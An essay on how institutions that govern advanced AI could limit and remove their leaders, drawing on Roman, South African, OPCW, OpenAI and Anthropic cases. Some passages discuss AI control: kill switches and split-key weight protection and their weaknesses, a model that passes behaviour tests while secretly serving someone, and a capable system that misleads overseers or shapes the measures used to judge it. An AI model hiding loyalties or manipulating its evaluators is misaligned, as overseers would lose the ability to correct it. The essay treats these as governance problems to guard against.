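In the Roman Republic, the Senate could respond to a crisis by having a dictator appointed for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. According to tradition, Cincinnatus won his war in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. Rost argues that the office worked because the dictator was not vastly more capable than his fellow citizens, shared their expectations, and would have suffered if he had stayed in office. The deadline alone could not force a dictator to leave, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

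South Africa's constitution makes a state of emergency harder to extend the longer it lasts. The emergency lapses after 21 days unless more than half of all members of the National Assembly vote to extend it. Each extension lasts up to three months, and every extension after the first requires the votes of 60% of the members.

A body that governs AI could similarly require more votes the longer its chief executive uses its most intrusive powers. For example, she might be allowed to take control of a developer's computers for a week on her own authority, for another month with the votes of 8 of the 15 council members, and for longer only with 10 votes.

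Applying the ladder to a halt in training would be dangerous, because 6 members could let training restart by refusing to extend the halt, even if the model was still unsafe after the first month. A halt also gives the leader less power than control of the computers does, so a simple majority should be enough to renew it each time. She could still use halts to help one company against its rivals, so she should have to publish her reasons.

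### Auditors and shared controls

An audit is worth little if the leader chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts.

The council can appoint the auditor instead, but the leader's supporters may control the council. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can force parliament to set up an inquiry. The same rule in a body that governs AI would give a minority information without letting it block decisions. The auditor should see who has used the most capable models, and for what. To search for hidden loyalties, she would also need to examine how the developer trained a model, because a model could pass every test of its behaviour and still secretly serve someone.

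Technical safeguards can enforce limits that a leader might otherwise ignore. Under Forethought's plan for "Intelsat for AGI", the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to agree to unlock them. Both measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has created AGI.

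In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this. In the simplest version, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line and the secret, but a single holder learns nothing because many lines pass through the same point. To require six holders, the scheme replaces the line with a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

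Both safeguards have weaknesses. Splitting the key protects stored weights, but a data centre has to unlock them to run the model, and someone there might then copy them. Four founders could also lock out the other five. The switches work on a running model, but the American government could try to disconnect those in the United States.

If any founder can use a switch alone, mistakes and threats become more likely. Suppose each of the nine founders independently has a 5% chance of shutting down the project without good reason in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 37%. Requiring two to act together lowers that chance to about 7%, but then a lone founder that discovers a real takeover can't stop it. One solution is to let any founder order a one-day shutdown and require a second founder to extend it.

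### How hard should removal be?

Removal that is too easy lets a powerful member get rid of a head who inspects its companies too closely, but if it is too hard, a bad leader stays and can use the body's AI systems to strengthen her position.

Impeaching Yoon required the support of two-thirds of all members of South Korea's parliament, or 200 votes. The first attempt failed because most of his party boycotted the vote and only 195 members took part. A week later, 204 members voted to impeach him. Yoon lost his powers that day, and the Constitutional Court removed him 111 days later.

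Immediate suspension is especially valuable in a body that governs AI, because a leader under investigation should not keep her access to the models. But a suspension that is easy to impose and has no time limit is effectively a dismissal, so suspensions should expire unless an independent panel rules against the leader within, say, 60 days.

Germany avoids a vacancy by requiring parliament to elect a new chancellor in the same vote that removes the old one. Such a vote has succeeded only once, in 1982. In 1972, Willy Brandt survived one by two votes in a secret ballot, and it later emerged that East Germany's secret service had bribed at least one opposition member.

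### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2000 the members renewed his four-year term by acclamation, extending it to May 2005. In early 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have led to inspections there while the United States was preparing for war.

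The treaty explained how to appoint a Director-General but not how to dismiss one. The United States first asked the 41-member Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign, but lost the vote. It then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002. *Judgment No. 2232*, the 2003 ruling on the dismissal by the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, records both votes.

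| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, March | 17 | 5 | 18 | Passes, with 77% | Fails, 11 short of 28 (the actual rule) |
| Full membership, April | 48 | 7 | 43 | Passes, with 87% (the actual rule) | Fails, at least 18 short |

If the two bodies had exchanged rules, both results would have been reversed. The abstainers might have voted differently under another rule, but the United States clearly gained from being able to try again in a body where abstentions didn't count. A founding agreement should therefore name one body that can remove the leader and set one majority for doing so, preferably defined as a share of all members.

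Money also influenced the result. Bustani told the Tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. An AI body that collected contributions several years in advance would be harder to threaten this way.

The organisation argued that the Administrative Tribunal had no power to review the dismissal because it was a political decision, and that a loss of confidence was reason enough for it. The Tribunal rejected both arguments. It found the stated reasons extremely vague, and held that members could not dismiss a head whenever they liked, because a fixed term protects the head's independence. It left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body.

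The ruling came 15 months after Bustani's dismissal. By then he had a successor, and he hadn't asked for his job back. The Tribunal awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages (he had asked for €1 million) and €5,000 in costs. The organisation had to pay, rather than the United States, which had demanded his removal and still got the new Director-General it wanted.

A court that can only award money gives an independent leader weak protection against dismissal. In an AI body, the court should be able to suspend a dismissal for a few weeks while it checks the procedure. A caretaker could run the body in the meantime.

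*Casenote*, a commentary on the Tribunal's ruling, reasonably objects that the head of an international organisation is more than an employee. A head whom most members no longer trust may be unable to do the job, even without misconduct. A body could let two-thirds of all members remove its head for loss of confidence, after published charges and a hearing, and require only a simple majority if an independent panel has found serious misconduct.

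### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had undisputed legal power to dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Sam Altman, saying with few details that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor that had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, also signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

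The directors had enough votes to remove Altman but lacked the cooperation of people they needed. Employees may have trusted Altman, but many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. The board had not prepared a public case for the dismissal or a permanent successor. It named one interim chief executive on the Friday and another by the Monday. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

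As AI does more of a company's work, employees' threats to leave will matter less. That could make it easier for a board to dismiss a leader whom the staff support, or for a leader to ignore the staff's objections. Whether a removal takes effect may depend on who controls the AI systems on the day of the vote. A decision to remove a leader should therefore give the caretaker her access to those systems immediately.

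### Who can remove the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI?

Anthropic has divided power over its board between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, that elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. A single founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's shares were trading publicly by 20 November.

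*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This arrangement protects them from investors, but it leaves outsiders with no ordinary way to replace trustees who neglect their duties. The trust agreement is not public, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque.

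The trust has the formal power to replace enough directors to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but a vacancy can leave its appointees without a majority. In early October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the seven board seats and had filled three. If those three directors disagreed with the other three, the chief executive could break the tie, loops reports. Any body with such a tie-breaking rule should at least not apply it to votes on the chief executive's own dismissal.

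Anthropic's seven founders cast their 50.1% of the votes as a block, so any four of them who agree can outvote all the other shareholders. If the founders can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders lose this voting power once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

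Anthropic's employees get special shares that let them vote only on limited matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to use these shares as tie-breakers on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If this reading is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used by threatening to leave. The trust could then struggle to remove a chief executive whom both the founders and the staff wanted to keep.

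According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms once the founders' share is gone, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. A hostile buyer would normally need to win two annual elections to replace a majority, but the same delay would protect a bad board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, is to sit on the nominations committee, also according to the report. A stock exchange exemption for companies controlled by one holder allows this.

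Under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them, although it began with only about 26% of the shares. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. At first, nearly all of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (from October 2025) |
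|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The trust elects most, and shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the vote going to the founders' share | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Who chooses the trustees or foundation directors | The existing trustees | The existing foundation directors |
| Where the chief executive has a say | On the board and through the founders' share | On both boards |

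Anthropic's separation of trustees from directors protects better against a chief executive who dominates the board. Neither company lets the public vote on who supervises its leaders.

### Can overseers follow what they oversee?

In October 2026 Anthropic's four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees can take expert advice, but they still have to judge it.

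Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that overseers can follow what they oversee. Legislators don't know as much as central bankers, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head about it, and replace her. If she explains it badly, they can still check inflation and replace her. Rost worries that these checks would all fail together if an AI system were so far beyond human understanding that people could neither interpret its results nor judge its explanations, and might not be able to switch it off.

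If three independent checks each miss an abuse 10% of the time, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. But if all three rely on the same AI system to explain the evidence, and it misleads them 10% of the time, they can miss one abuse in ten. A council whose chief executive uses AI should therefore get advice from another developer's models, although similar training could still lead both developers' models to make the same mistakes.

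Rost considers the objection that the argument is circular, because a test that requires people to understand their rulers is bound to fail a ruler nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, so it isn't rigged. Those results show that the test can distinguish between institutions, but they don't show that overseers always need to follow the reasoning behind a decision.

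People can sometimes check work they don't understand. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can compare hospitals' death rates, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof too long for anyone to read. Rost answers that a far more capable system might influence the measures people use to judge it, and that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. This answer is convincing for rare decisions, such as whether to release an unusually dangerous model, where a track record may come too late, but less so for routine work with results that outsiders can measure for themselves. Rost suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

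Understanding a dispute is also not enough by itself. Most of the states that voted on Bustani's dismissal could follow the dispute, but the outcome depended largely on money. OpenAI's directors knew whom they were dismissing and why, but the company's employees decided the outcome.

A human leader who relies on AI falls between the central banker and Rost's superhuman system. She may not understand the advice she follows, in which case she can't explain it to the council. The council could require her, before she acts, to give reasons that its own experts can check. But this would limit her to advice that people can understand, and she would lose some of what makes the AI useful. That loss is reasonable when the decision is to publish a model's weights, which can't be undone, but harder to justify when the council can reverse the decision the next morning.
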